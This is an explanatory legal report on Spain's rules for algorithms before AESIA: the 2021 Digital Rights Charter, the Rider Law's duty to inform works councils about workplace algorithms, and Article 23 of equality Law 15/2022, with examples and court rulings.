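# Spain's rules on algorithms before its AI supervisory agency: the Digital Rights Charter, the Rider Law and Article 23 of Law 15/2022

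## The Digital Rights Charter of July 2021 and the law already in force

Public bodies and companies use software to help decide who qualifies for a benefit, whose tax return to inspect and which applicants get an interview. An algorithm here is a set of rules that turns data about a person into a result, whether a programmer wrote the rules or a computer derived them from past cases. Sometimes the result takes effect as the decision without anyone reviewing it. More often, the software scores, ranks or flags cases, and a person considers the result before deciding. Before 2021, the law in Spain dealt mostly with decisions made without human review.

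Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases authorised by law. European data protection authorities held in 2018 that a decision is still "solely" automated if an official routinely applies a machine's output with no real influence on the result, but not if the official weighs that output.

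Article 41 of Law 40/2015, on the Spanish public sector, has a similar limit. It covers acts that an administration performs entirely by electronic means, with no public employee directly involved. The administration must name in advance the body in charge of programming, supervision and quality control, and the body responsible if someone challenges the result. The constitutional lawyer Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, in *La Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2022), considers these safeguards scant and gives tax inspection as an example of what they do not cover. A royal decree of 2007 keeps the software that selects taxpayers for inspection confidential, and taxpayers cannot appeal against their selection.

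The national AI strategy of December 2020 changed none of this. Gobierno de España's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* is a policy plan, which presents AI as a source of economic, environmental and social transformation and Spain as well placed to benefit. AESIA, the state agency that supervises AI in Spain, came later, with a statute that the government approved in August 2023. The main texts appeared in this order:

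- December 2020: the national AI strategy.
- April 2021: the European Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act.
- 11 May 2021: Royal Decree-law 9/2021, the first version of the Rider Law, on delivery platform workers and on information about algorithms at work.
- 14 July 2021: the Digital Rights Charter.
- 28 September 2021: Law 12/2021, which replaced the decree-law.
- 12 July 2022: Law 15/2022 on equal treatment and non-discrimination, whose Article 23 concerns AI and automated decision-making.
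- 22 August 2023: Royal Decree 729/2023, containing AESIA's Statute.
- 13 June 2024: the EU AI Act.

### How the government drafted the Charter

Work on the Charter began in June 2020 at the Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), then part of the economy ministry. SEDIA assigned the drafting to an advisory group led by Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, an administrative lawyer and former justice minister. The group also included five rapporteurs, twelve other experts, and representatives of two ministries and the data protection agency. According to a footnote in the Charter, individual members do not necessarily share all of its proposals.

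Outsiders had several chances to comment on the charter. In *Carta de Derechos digitales*, its submission to the final consultation, the DAIA network says its administrative lawyers had already sent in a paper in July 2020, before any text existed, and comments on a first draft in September. The government published a full draft in November and took comments into December. Cotino Hueso reports more than 250 contributions, from bodies including Telefónica, the trade union UGT, Wikimedia and Barcelona city council. Thirty-five of the proposals concerned the section on public administration. Barcelona wanted a right to an explanation in every field, not only in government and the workplace.

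The final text followed in July 2021. It also met a milestone in Spain's recovery plan, as the trade news site ESMARTCITY (2021) reported.

The final Charter's sections on AI and public bodies omit four commitments from the November draft, *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2020). These were a right not to face a solely automated decision, a duty to tell people when an AI system is talking to them, a ban on AI that manipulates people's will where fundamental rights are at stake, and prior approval of every algorithmic system that a public body uses for decisions. Omitting the first matters little, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies anyway. Omitting the disclosure duty and the manipulation ban was more of a loss in 2021, although the EU AI Act later brought in binding rules on both. A royal decree of March 2021 already required a form of prior approval, an authorising resolution, but only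 for wholly automated action in the central state administration. Cotino Hueso, who had argued for prior approval through the DAIA network, thought the Charter should have kept it.

Elsewhere, the final text uses softer verbs than the draft. In the draft, people's rights regarding AI "will also apply" to administrative action; in the final text, public bodies "will promote" them. The preamble to the draft, SEDIA's *Carta de Derechos Digitales*, describes the aim as "descriptive, prospective and prescriptive", and the final version replaces "prescriptive" with "assertive". Both versions deny the Charter any normative character, so these changes reduced its ambition but not its legal force.

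### The provisions on algorithms and AI

Gobierno de España's *Carta Derechos Digitales* (2021) has 28 sections, on subjects from pseudonyms to brain implants. Section XXV, the general one on AI, begins with the principles that AI must centre on the person, pursue the common good and do no harm. It then sets out a right to non-discrimination in decisions, data use and processes that rely on AI, whatever the origin or cause of the bias. It also sets "conditions" of transparency, auditability, explainability, traceability, human oversight and governance. Auditability means that someone can check how a system behaves, and traceability means that a record allows them to reconstruct how it reached a result. Information about the system must be understandable. The section does not specify which of these duties fall on the developer of a system and which on the company or ministry that uses it,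 or how much testing would be enough.

The last paragraph of section XXV, XXV.3, is the most specific. It gives people a right to request human supervision and intervention, and to contest automated decisions by AI systems that affect their personal life or property. Cotino Hueso (2024), in *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, a training text for judges, reads this as adding to Article 22 of the GDPR. The wording gives him some support, since XXV.3 does not require the effect to be significant. But the GDPR starts from a right not to be subject to the automated decision at all, whereas XXV.3 allows the decision and gives the person a remedy afterwards. XXV.3 also still presupposes that the AI system made the decision, so it is hard to apply to a score that an official merely consulted.

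The Charter goes considerably further for public bodies. Section XVIII.6 sets out a right to good digital administration and a right to know, in each specific procedure, that the administration uses AI, how the system works, which data it uses, its margin of error, its scope, and whether it takes the decision. The margin of error, which was not in the November draft, can help someone contest a refusal, because a program that misjudges one applicant in twenty deserves less deference than one that misjudges one in ten thousand. The disclosure also covers systems that do not take the decision, so it includes the scoring and flagging software that Article 41 of Law 40/2015 leaves out.

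The Charter is weaker on source code, providing only that a law "may regulate" access to it, especially to check for discriminatory results. Cotino Hueso (2022) reports that an earlier wording had "will regulate". Access to source code was already being litigated in Spain over BOSCO, the government program that checks applications for the discounted electricity tariff.

Under the Charter, people also have a right to a plain-language explanation of any decision taken in the digital environment, including the legal rules, the technology and the criteria that the administration applied to the case. Much of this restates an existing duty, because Article 35 of Law 39/2015 already required reasons for nearly all administrative acts. The new part is that people may also demand an explanation when an official departs from what the system proposed. Cotino Hueso had suggested that rule during the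 drafting, arguing that citizens deserve to know why a human overrode the machine. The rule may give busy officials one more reason to agree with the software, since disagreeing brings an additional duty to explain.

A decision is discretionary when the law lets the official choose between several lawful outcomes. XVIII.6(d) reserves such decisions for people unless a legal rule provides for automation with adequate safeguards. The November draft required a rule with the rank of a statute, but the final text accepts any legal rule, so a government could make the exception by decree. German law is stricter. Cotino Hueso notes that it permits fully automated administrative acts only where a legal provision allows them and no discretion is involved.

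Section XVIII.7 then calls for an impact assessment, a study of how a system may harm people's rights, when public bodies design algorithms for automated or semi-automated decisions. The GDPR already requires such studies for high-risk processing of personal data. The Charter's assessment covers all digital rights, and "semi-automated" again includes systems that only assist human decision-makers. During the consultation, a group on AI and human rights asked the government to specify who must carry out the assessment and whether to publish it, but the final text specifies neither.

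Under Section XIX, on work, employers must tell workers' legal representatives about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to employment. The drafters took this wording from the Rider Law, a binding law of two months earlier, and it is narrower in two respects than the November draft of the Charter. That draft would have required employers to inform the affected workers as well as their representatives, and it would have covered the data fed into the algorithm and the evaluation of its results.

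Section XIX.6 adds to the law already in force and is one of the more demanding passages in the Charter. Any development or use of algorithms at work "will require" a data protection impact assessment. The assessment must also examine the Charter's own ethical principles and AI rights, the gender perspective, and direct and indirect discrimination, with special attention to workers' rights to combine work and family life. For example, a shift-allocation program that rewards constant availability may penalise mothers, who more often care for children, even if it never processes data on workers' sex. An assessment that looks only at privacy could easily miss this kind of indirect discrimination.

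Section VIII.1 of the Charter encourages specific measures, where appropriate, to ensure that data and algorithms are free of gender bias; the draft referred only to applying a gender perspective to digital transformation. Section XX.6 envisages conditions for sandboxes, controlled settings in which firms test new products or business models. Sandboxes later became one of AESIA's tasks. Section XXVIII is a single sentence in which the government undertakes to adopt appropriate measures, within its powers, to make the Charter effective, but it sets no deadline and names no responsible body.

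### What "no normative character" means

The Charter is a government document that Parliament did not pass, and it does not by itself create rights or duties that a court could enforce. Many of its sections read like a statute, with verbs such as "will guarantee" and "will require", but the Charter sets no penalties for breaching them.

If a ministry's software refuses someone a subsidy and the ministry does not disclose the margin of error, she cannot sue over that omission on the basis of section XVIII.6 of the Charter alone. She needs a rule from elsewhere, such as the GDPR, the duty to give reasons in Law 39/2015 or the legislation on access to public information. Section XXVII of the Charter mentions a right to judicial protection in digital environments, but "in accordance with" existing legislation, so she would still need a rule from that legislation.

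The Charter can still have indirect legal effects. A legislator may copy a provision into a statute or refer to the Charter, as Article 23 of Law 15/2022 does. A judge may cite it to support one reading of a vague binding rule over another. According to the preamble, the Charter offers public authorities a frame of reference and suggests principles for applying existing rights to new technology.

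Unlike Spain's charter, Portugal's Charter of Human Rights in the Digital Age is a statute, Law 27/2021 of 17 May. Cotino Hueso nevertheless considers the Spanish text deeper and its section on public administration clearly better.

### Is the Charter empty?

Cotino Hueso is also the Charter's most useful critic, partly because he wanted it to succeed. He had helped to organise two of the expert submissions and approved of the decision to write a non-binding text, but he complains that the government wasted the freedom this gave it. Because the Charter had no legal force, it could have been a letter to the Three Kings, the Spanish equivalent of a letter to Santa Claus, listing everything the law ought to contain. Instead he found mostly declarations and encouragement, and little that statutes or case law had not already settled. He made an exception for section XVIII, which he counts among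 the Charter's best contributions.

The Comité de Bioética de España (2021), a state advisory body, made a different objection when it examined the draft in January 2021. It welcomed the initiative and called a charter necessary, but it found the requirement that technology respect human dignity largely empty, because nothing else in the draft made it concrete. In the committee's view, the drafters had treated the digital environment as neutral, when companies had designed it to extract data and predict behaviour. The draft protected people against public authorities but did not make those companies responsible for their designs, and it gave parents and teachers duties they could not fulfil. The committee thought such a charter might even do harm by legitimising the existing digital environment.

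The final version did little to address this. The sentence on dignity became weaker. In the draft, technological development "must" take dignity into account, but in the final text this "will be promoted". A new passage on the largest online platforms only notes that authorities may control them under the terms of European law. A section on business requires firms to respect digital rights "as the legislation on the matter requires", which adds nothing to that legislation.

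Defenders of the Charter mostly concede the point about legal force but argue that it matters less than the critics think. Jesús Herrero, director general of the state digital agency Red.es, and Luisa Alli of Fundación Hermes defended national charters as effective in raising awareness and driving public policy (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025). According to an article in Telos, the magazine of Fundación Telefónica, the Charter is important as a conceptual framework and has served as a basis for legislation on labour and algorithmic transparency. These sources have an interest in defending the Charter, because Red.es pays for the programme that promotes it and both foundations take part in that programme.

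The dates also weaken the claim about labour law. The Rider Law's duty to inform workers' representatives entered Spanish law in May 2021, before the Charter existed in final form. The Charter's November 2020 draft already contained such a duty, but its wording differed from the decree-law's, and the Charter later changed to match the decree-law.

The Charter can be better defended against the charge of repetition. According to its preamble, it is meant to spell out how existing fundamental rights apply, not to create new ones. Cotino Hueso himself agrees with that approach and values the Charter as a codification that puts scattered rules in one place. He also has little doubt that it influenced the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles of 2022 and the Ibero-American charter of 2023. The charge is wrong for software that assists officials without replacing them. Neither Article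 22 of the GDPR nor Article 41 of Law 40/2015 gave people a general right to learn such a system's margin of error, or to be told why an official had departed from its advice. The Charter put those ideas into an official text, although it could not make any ministry act on them.

### What the government has done with it since

Most of the follow-up has consisted of agreements between Red.es and universities, foundations and professional bodies. Red.es' *Resolución de 29 de mayo de 2024* (2024) published an agreement to create a Digital Rights Observatory. Red.es' *Resolución de 13 de mayo de 2024* (2024) contains a parallel agreement on rights in "new digital environments", whose signatories include the national council of Spanish lawyers and OdiseIA, an association that studies the social impact of AI. When the government presented the Observatory in February 2025, ESMARTCITY (2025) reported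 a budget of 10.83 million euros for the whole Digital Rights Programme.

The work plan consists of research and publicity, although the name suggests a watchdog. Red.es' *Resolución de 7 de mayo de 2026* (2026) contains the revised version, which nineteen organisations have signed with Red.es under the coordination of Fundación Hermes. They are to produce an annual survey of how Spaniards perceive digital rights, an annual report on the development of those rights in Spain, and reports on how legislation and case law have taken them up. The reports on legislation and case law come closest to checking whether the Charter has had any effect. Other tasks include courses, podcasts, debating tournaments and the promotion of similar charters in Latin America.

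The revision raised the ceiling for the Observatory agreement to 5.31 million euros. Red.es pays 80 per cent of that from EU recovery funds, and the participants contribute the rest in kind. The revision's 623,000 euros of new spending is all for outreach, with 423,000 for an international congress on digital rights in Barcelona and 200,000 for a youth campaign that recruits influencers as ambassadors.

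In February 2026 the technology industry association DigitalES reported on a conference it had held about the Charter as a reference for companies (*Building ethical companies in the digital age*, 2026). The sessions covered data governance, the use of AI and risk management. The revised work plan also provides for a companion "Charter of Digital Duties", which Fundación Hermes is to draft through working groups and seminars.

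## The Rider Law of 2021 and the right to information about algorithms at work

The Charter took its wording on algorithms at work from the Rider Law, which binds employers. That law arose from a dispute over the employment status of the couriers, or riders, who deliver meals and groceries for apps. The platforms signed them up as self-employed, without an employee's paid holidays or protection against dismissal. The Labour Inspectorate, which enforces Spanish employment law, often considered them employees, and its work led to many of the lawsuits that followed. Courts gave conflicting rulings until 25 September 2020, when the Supreme Court held that a courier for the platform Glovo was an employee.

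Spanish law recognises an employee partly by dependence, which means working inside an organisation that someone else runs. Dependence is harder to see when a courier works through an app and has no foreman. The court reasoned that it had never required absolute subordination, and that digital systems now let companies control work in new ways. The preamble to *Ley 12/2021, de 28 de septiembre* (2021), published in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, adds that a courier's freedom to choose hours or refuse orders is illusory if he is offered less work later for using it.

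The government opened talks with the unions CCOO and UGT and the employers' associations CEOE and CEPYME on 28 October 2020, a month after the judgment. All five agreed on a text on 10 March 2021. The government enacted it as an emergency decree, *Real Decreto-ley 9/2021, de 11 de mayo* (2021), which gave companies three months to prepare. Parliament then passed Law 12/2021, which contained the same two operative clauses and replaced the decree-law at the end of September.

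One of those clauses, a general duty to inform about algorithms, applies well beyond couriers. Those who challenged the decree-law's constitutionality called this duty "extravagant" in a law for one sector, and accused the government of using the couriers' case to reform information rights in every company (BOE, 2023). That description is fair, whether or not it supports their constitutional argument. But they were objecting to the use of an emergency decree, and Parliament later adopted the same duty by statute.

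### The presumption for couriers and the duty for every company

The clause on couriers creates a presumption of employment for people paid to deliver goods by a company that organises, directs and controls the work through an algorithm on a digital platform. The control may be direct, indirect or implicit. If a courier goes to court, the platform has to show that the courier is not an employee. The presumption does not extend to people who clean homes, drive passengers or translate documents through an app.

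The other clause added paragraph (d) to Article 64.4 of the Workers' Statute, Spain's main employment law. It gives the works council, the elected body that represents a company's employees, a right to information from the employer about certain algorithms and AI systems. This right applies at banks, hospitals and car factories as well as at delivery platforms.

The two clauses are connected in practice. According to the preamble to Law 12/2021, the presumption depends on verifiable information about how platforms work, because a court cannot easily find hidden control in software that nobody outside the company understands.

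### What Article 64.4(d) requires

The employer must disclose the "parameters, rules and instructions" on which the algorithm or AI system is based. The law does not define these terms. The Labour Ministry tried to define them in a practical guide of May 2022, *Información algorítmica en el ámbito laboral*, which interprets the law but has no legal force. The labour law scholar Lidia de la Iglesia Aza (2025) explains the ministry's interpretation in *El control del poder del algoritmo en el ámbito laboral*. Under it, companies should disclose the variables, meaning the factors the system uses, and the parameters, meaning the relative weight of each factor. Rules and instructions are the programming rules that lead to the decision. The ministry concedes that specialists disagree on the terms.

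The guide also asks for several things that the clause does not mention:

- the training data and their characteristics;
- error rates, where the system sorts people into profiles;
- any audit or impact assessment;
- the consequences of the decisions, including their effects on equality between women and men.

The employer has to explain all this in language that a person without technical training can follow. Article 64.6 of the Workers' Statute gives the ministry's view some support, because it already requires employers to give information in a form that workers' representatives can properly examine.

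The clause covers any algorithm that affects decisions that could influence working conditions, access to a job or keeping one, and it expressly includes profiling. In *Nadie da duros a cuatro pesetas*, Beltran de Heredia Ruiz points out that the program need not make the decision itself, so the duty is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. A ranking that a manager looks at and then ignores could fall under it. He thinks even an Excel formula might qualify, and the ministry's definition of an algorithm does not require a computer. Programs with no bearing on employment, such as one that only sets the price of a pizza, are not covered.

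The timing requirement is even vaguer, since Article 64.4 requires information at whatever intervals are appropriate to the case. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz interprets this as requiring information at least when the employer introduces the system and whenever the way it works changes. Software that keeps learning from new data would need more frequent reports, though not in real time.

The clause also has large gaps. It does not expressly require employers to hand over source code, and it gives the works council no veto, so an employer who has explained a system may go on using it. Individual workers get no right of their own, so a company without elected representatives has nobody to inform. Staff delegates, who do the works council's job in smaller firms, can also claim the information, but many of the smallest firms have no delegates.

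Since 5 October 2026 a decree, BOE's *Real Decreto 723/2026, de 9 de septiembre* (2026), has partly filled the last two gaps. It expands what employers must tell each new employee about the job. In its press release *El Gobierno aprueba blindar el derecho a la información* (2026), the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social promises workers access to the algorithmic criteria and rules that determine their working conditions. Existing employees can ask for missing information, and the employer has 30 days to answer. The transparency organisation Civio, in *Trabajo amplía la información que las empresas están obligadas a entregar* (2026), describes the new duty more narrowly, as disclosing whether algorithms decide on hours, tasks, pay, promotion or dismissal. That would be much less useful to workers than knowing the rules an algorithm applies, so a lot will depend on how employers and courts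 apply the decree.

### An example: shifts by score

Suppose a supermarket chain's 300 employees choose their shifts in an app, and those with the highest weekly score choose first. Punctuality makes up 40 per cent of the score, readiness to take shifts at short notice 35 per cent, and supervisors' ratings 25 per cent. Each is marked out of 100.

Ana has 100 for punctuality, 20 for short-notice shifts and 90 for ratings, so her score is 40 + 7 + 22.5 = 69.5. Luis has 90, 90 and 80, so his score is 36 + 31.5 + 20 = 87.5. Ana is more punctual and has better ratings from her supervisors, but Luis chooses well before her because she cannot come in at short notice. If most people in her position are mothers of small children, the app may discriminate indirectly against women.

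On the ministry's reading, the chain must tell the works council that the score exists, which three factors go into it, how much each one counts and how the ranking is used to assign shifts. If a computer derived the weights from past records, the chain must describe those records. It must also report any audit and explain how the system affects women and men.

The chain does not have to disclose its source code or the parts of the app that have nothing to do with staff. The clause concerns how the system works, so it gives the works council no obvious right to each employee's score.

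The employer and the council are likely to argue over the percentages. A cautious employer might list the three factors but claim that the weights are a trade secret. The council would then know that short-notice shifts count, but not that they outweigh Ana's advantage in everything else. Even with the full formula, the council could only bargain, complain to the Labour Inspectorate or go to court.

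### Trade secrets and the depth of disclosure

Beltran de Heredia Ruiz accepts that intellectual property and trade secret law may limit what a company has to disclose. Many employers buy their software, so disclosure could affect the supplier's intellectual property, and Spain has had a separate statute on trade secrets since 2019.

The preamble to the Rider Law expresses the greatest respect for trade secrets and adds that information about the labour effects of algorithms does not call those secrets into question. An employer can read this as a limit that lets it explain the effects on staff while keeping the algorithm's workings private. A union can answer that lawmakers had already considered the trade-secret objection and rejected it. The union's reading is stronger, because the clause itself covers the parameters, rules and instructions that make up those workings.

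EU law supports the same conclusion, though less directly. De la Iglesia Aza notes that the EU directive on trade secrets does not affect people's right of access to their own data. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that a person scored automatically by a company is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. If the company claims secrecy, it must show the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. This procedure protects individuals' rights over their personal data. A Spanish court could adopt it for works councils, but Article 64.4(d) does not require it to.

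Scholars also disagree about how detailed the explanation must be. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz argues that "parameters" covers the data fed into a system, since a neutral program can still discriminate if it learns from biased records. He would require less detail about rules and instructions, because exhaustive technical detail can be used to hide the answer. Aragüez Valenzuela, another labour lawyer, thinks the employer must also explain why it uses an algorithm at all. That duty is hard to find in the text of the law, and de la Iglesia Aza sees a practical difficulty when an outside firm has developed the system.

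Beltran de Heredia Ruiz suggests that the duty might require an audit of black-box systems, whose inner workings even their makers cannot readily explain. He admits that this could be expensive, but hopes the expense would push software companies to supply something like the leaflet in a box of medicine. Employers can object that nobody agreed to compulsory audits in the talks, and can cite the express statement in the decree-law's preamble that it adds no administrative burden. He answers that a company should know what it is buying before using it to manage people.

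De la Iglesia Aza doubts that the clause will help workers much. She calls it more a political declaration than a real gain, partly because the GDPR already protected the same information. This is hard to reconcile with her own analysis, in which the clause covers decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR and gives representatives a collective right. Her practical objection is much stronger. Most representatives lack the training and money to examine an algorithm, overloaded labour courts are not much better equipped, and a system that keeps learning may soon differ from the one the employer described. She would give the technical work to an independent body, perhaps AESIA, although AESIA's Statute leaves labour matters to the Labour Inspectorate.

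### The wording shared with the Charter

Section XIX.2(b) of the Digital Rights Charter repeats the core of Article 64.4(d) word for word, but in the Charter the duty follows from the use of digital devices and tools at work.

A draft of the decree-law on CCOO's website already contains the clause in its final form, which suggests that the wording came out of the talks with unions and employers. The final Charter adopted this wording and dropped its 2020 draft's reference to the data fed into the algorithm. The Labour Ministry's 2022 guide includes the data again, so on this point the official reading for companies is now closer to the Charter's draft than to its final text.

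### Enforcement and court rulings

A works council that gets no answer can complain to the Labour Inspectorate. Violating representatives' information rights is a serious offence under Spanish labour law, and since October 2021 the fine for a serious offence has been 751 to 7,500 euros. A large company could easily find it cheaper to pay the fine than to explain its software.

Under the Inspectorate's strategic plan for 2025 to 2027, inspectors are to pay special attention to discriminatory bias where AI determines or influences a company's decisions. They may call on public bodies with technical expertise. De la Iglesia Aza finds the Spanish approach more wishful than real, because the authorities have not specified the technical means or the procedure for such checks.

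She gives no compliance rate for Article 64.4(d), and the figures she cites on use are European. According to a 2025 survey, about 42 per cent of EU workers may already have been subject to algorithmic management, but in a 2024 survey only 14.5 per cent of companies reported using it. Large companies employ more people and probably use more software, which would explain part of the difference. Some employers may also not recognise their scheduling or ranking tools as algorithms, in which case they will not inform anybody about them.

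In the most important Spanish case so far, workers' representatives at a large contact-centre company asked how it used algorithms, including the system that assigned variable days off. The company denied using algorithms to manage staff. On 4 July 2025 the National High Court found that it did use them, and that it had violated the union's freedom of association, a fundamental right, by withholding the information. The court ordered the company to end the violation, hand over the information and pay compensation.

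The judgment matters more to unions than the fine because it treats a missing document as a breach of a fundamental right. It also weakens the claim that the clause is redundant, since the judges did not mention the GDPR. But the dispute was largely about whether the algorithm existed, so the judgment does little to settle how much an employer may keep secret. The Supreme Court could also still disagree.

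An earlier case shows that workers who know an algorithm's result can use it to challenge a decision. A public company in Galicia normally promoted staff according to an automated assessment of their skills. The system ranked first a woman who had previously been released from her job for full-time union work, but the company passed her over. The High Court of Justice of Galicia held in May 2023 that departing from the result without good reason was discrimination. The ruling resembles the Charter's requirement that officials explain why they depart from a system's proposal, although the court relied on ordinary discrimination law. It also treats the algorithm's ranking as a neutral starting point, but the ranking may not be neutral.

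Such rulings are rare. When de la Iglesia Aza searched legal databases for "transparency" and "algorithm", she found very little apart from cases about platform workers' status. The lack of rulings could mean that companies comply or, equally, that works councils do not know what to ask for. CCOO evidently expects resistance, since in 2026 it added a study on algorithmic transparency and employers' refusal to inform to its *Guía para la intervención sindical*, a handbook for union action on AI.

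### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU Platform Work Directive, *Directiva (UE) 2024/2831* (Parlamento Europeo y Consejo de la Unión Europea, 2024), goes further than Spanish law, but only for work organised through digital platforms. It covers all such work in the EU, wherever the company is based. Besides making it easier to establish who is an employee, it requires human oversight of automated decisions, such as suspending a worker's account, and forbids platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state. Workers' representatives may also bring in an expert of their choice, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country. That would meet much of de la Iglesia Aza's practical objection for platform workers, but not for the works council of a supermarket chain, which the directive does not cover.

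Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Spain's Labour Ministry (Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social) did not open a preliminary consultation until 31 July 2026, and closed it two weeks later. In its *Consulta pública previa sobre el anteproyecto de ley* (2026), the ministry acknowledges that the directive goes beyond current Spanish law in scope and in the rights it protects, and concludes that a new law is the only option. That law must also fit a new International Labour Organization convention on platform work, which takes a partly different approach. According to RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública para ampliar la aplicación de la Ley* (2026), the law would extend to services such as domestic work and transport.

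Its details are uncertain. *Spain* (2026), a database entry by the EU agency Eurofound, describes a draft bill that would extend the presumption of employment to all platforms and cover subcontractors that work under a platform's algorithm. The ministry's consultation paper contains no draft bill and sets out only the problems a future bill should address and the aims it should pursue.

The consultation is the last known official step as of early December 2026. It left less than four months to draft a bill and take it through Parliament, although the government could again use a decree-law, as it did for couriers in 2021. Until a new law takes effect, the presumption of employment in the Workers' Statute still covers only deliveries.

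## Article 23 of Law 15/2022 and algorithms in public administration

Article 23 of Law 15/2022, Spain's general law on equal treatment, deals with the software that public bodies use to decide applications for benefits and grants. Its four short paragraphs mostly encourage rather than require. A works council can go to the Labour Inspectorate or to court if an employer refuses to explain an algorithm, but Article 23 gives applicants no comparable remedy. Other articles of the same law are much stronger and provide most of the legal protection against a biased public algorithm.

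### How AI entered an equality law

The Socialist party had promised a general equality law since 2007 and, by its own count, had brought one to Parliament four times. In January 2021 its group in Congress, the lower house, published the bill that later passed. On 16 February, Congress agreed to consider it, according to the *Toma en consideración* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2021).

The AI article was almost certainly in the bill from the start. The drafting committee's report of spring 2022, *Informe de la Ponencia* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2022), labels new articles as new, including one on culture and sport, but treats the AI article, then number 21, as existing text that the committee amended. The Socialists therefore proposed to legislate on algorithms in public administration about six months before the government presented the final Charter.

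The committee revised the article through a compromise between amendments from four groups, including Unidas Podemos (the Socialists' coalition partner) and the liberal party Ciudadanos. The report marks only the last paragraph, on a quality seal for algorithms, as new.

The Equality Committee hardly discussed AI when it debated the bill on 27 April 2022. The session record (Congreso de los Diputados, 2022) is mostly about fines, racism against Roma people and the surveillance of Catalan separatists. Lourdes Méndez Monasterio, of the far-right party Vox, listed AI among the matters that existing law already covered, and cited the law on the public sector. Her claim is true only of fully automated acts, because Article 41 of that law does not cover software that advises an official. María Auxiliadora Pérez Díaz, of the conservative Partido Popular, complained that the Socialists had rejected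 her party's proposals on AI.

The Senate made six changes to the bill in June (*Enmiendas del Senado mediante mensaje motivado*, Congreso de los Diputados, 2022), none of them to the AI article. Congress gave its final approval on 30 June 2022 (*Aprobación definitiva*, Congreso de los Diputados, 2022).

### What the four paragraphs require

Article 23(1) of *Ley 15/2022, de 12 de julio, integral para la igualdad de trato* (BOE, 2022) provides that, where technically feasible, public administrations "will favour" the introduction of mechanisms so that the algorithms they use in decision-making take into account bias minimisation, transparency and accountability. A ministry could plausibly comply by circulating guidelines. The next sentence is firmer. It requires the mechanisms to cover an algorithm's design and training data and address its potential discriminatory impact, but this matters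 only once a ministry has set up a mechanism. The paragraph ends by providing that impact assessments to detect discriminatory bias "will be promoted".

Paragraph 2 requires administrations to "prioritise" transparency in design and implementation, and the capacity to interpret the resulting decisions. If a ministry is choosing between two programs for ranking grant applications, one slightly more accurate and the other much easier to explain, paragraph 2 gives it a reason to buy the second. However, paragraph 2 does not require the ministry to explain anything to the applicants it turns down.

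Only paragraph 3 mentions companies. Under it, companies and public administrations "will promote" the use of AI that is ethical, trustworthy and respectful of fundamental rights, following EU recommendations in particular. It is unclear what a company would have to do, or fail to do, to break this rule.

Paragraph 4, a single sentence, provides that a quality seal for algorithms "will be promoted". It does not specify who will promote or award the seal, or what requirements an algorithm must meet to receive it.

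The article sets no deadline and names no supervisor. Its best feature is its broad scope, since paragraphs 1 and 2 cover algorithms "involved" in decisions. They therefore apply even when an official only consults an algorithm's score, and to simple programs as well as AI.

### What stayed in the Charter, and what Valencia did

Article 23 refers to the Charter by name, along with the national AI strategy and European initiatives. It adopts the Charter's general aims for public bodies but none of the individual rights in section XVIII. It gives applicants no right to know that an administration uses AI in their case or what the system's margin of error is. It also omits the duty to explain why an official departed from the system's proposal and the limit on automating discretionary decisions. It includes the impact assessment, but only as something to promote.

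The Valencian region had adopted more specific rules three months earlier. Its Law 1/2022 of 13 April, on transparency and good governance, requires public bodies to publish a list of the algorithmic or AI systems that affect administrative procedures or public services. For each system, they must describe in understandable terms how it is designed and works, state its level of risk and give a contact point.

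A journalist can check compliance with the Valencian rule by opening a website, but nobody can check in the same way whether a ministry has "favoured" a mechanism. However, the Valencian law does not require public bodies to publish source code, and it does not bind the national ministries.

### A first regulation or a statement of intentions?

Article 23 was at most the first article in a national statute to deal with AI across the whole public administration. Some commentators have called it Spain's first positive regulation of AI, but that is hard to defend because the Rider Law had already imposed a duty on employers that expressly covers AI systems, and Valencia had legislated on AI in public bodies. Others have called Article 23 a statement of intentions.

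The other description fits Article 23 well but not the rest of the law. Under Article 26, acts and rules that cause discrimination on the grounds the law protects are void. Article 27 requires whoever discriminates to compensate the victim and, where possible, restore their earlier position. Once a victim has proved discrimination, the law presumes moral damage. Under Article 30, if a claimant produces well-founded indications of discrimination, the other side must show an objective, reasonable and sufficiently proven justification. These articles don't mention algorithms, but they apply however the discrimination came about.

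Suppose a city council uses software to rank applications for a rent subsidy, and refuses 45% of applicants over 65 but only 20% of younger applicants with similar incomes. A pensioner who was refused could present those figures as strong initial evidence of discrimination. The council would then have to justify the difference, and the software's low ranking of her application would not be a justification. If the council could not justify the difference, the refusal would be void and she could claim compensation.

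Her difficulty is getting the figures, because one refusal letter does not show a pattern and the council holds the data that would. Article 23 encourages the council to look for such patterns but does not oblige it to tell her what it finds. The remedies are therefore strongest for people who already have this kind of evidence, since Article 23 does not guarantee access to it.

Article 25 may help more than Article 23. It requires sufficient methods to detect discrimination and measures to prevent it. A breach can lead to administrative liability and, where appropriate, civil or criminal liability. A lawyer could argue that a public body lacks a sufficient method of detection if it uses software to rank thousands of people and never tests the results for bias. On that reading, Article 25 would often require the bias tests that Article 23 only promotes.

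#### Penalties

The law's list of infringements does not mention Article 23, but it includes a general clause that could in theory cover it. Article 47.2 makes formal irregularities in complying with the law minor infringements, even if they have no discriminatory effect, and Article 48 sets fines of 300 to 10,000 euros for them. To apply the clause to Article 23, however, an authority would need to identify a specific formality that somebody had omitted, which is difficult when the duty is to favour or promote something.

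Discrimination is a serious infringement, with fines of 10,001 to 40,000 euros. Very serious cases, such as discrimination on several grounds at once, carry fines of up to 500,000 euros. Officials acting in their posts face fines at the top of the range. But Article 52 leaves each administration to open cases and impose penalties within its own field, so a ministry could judge the use of its own software. The shifted burden of proof also does not apply in penalty proceedings.

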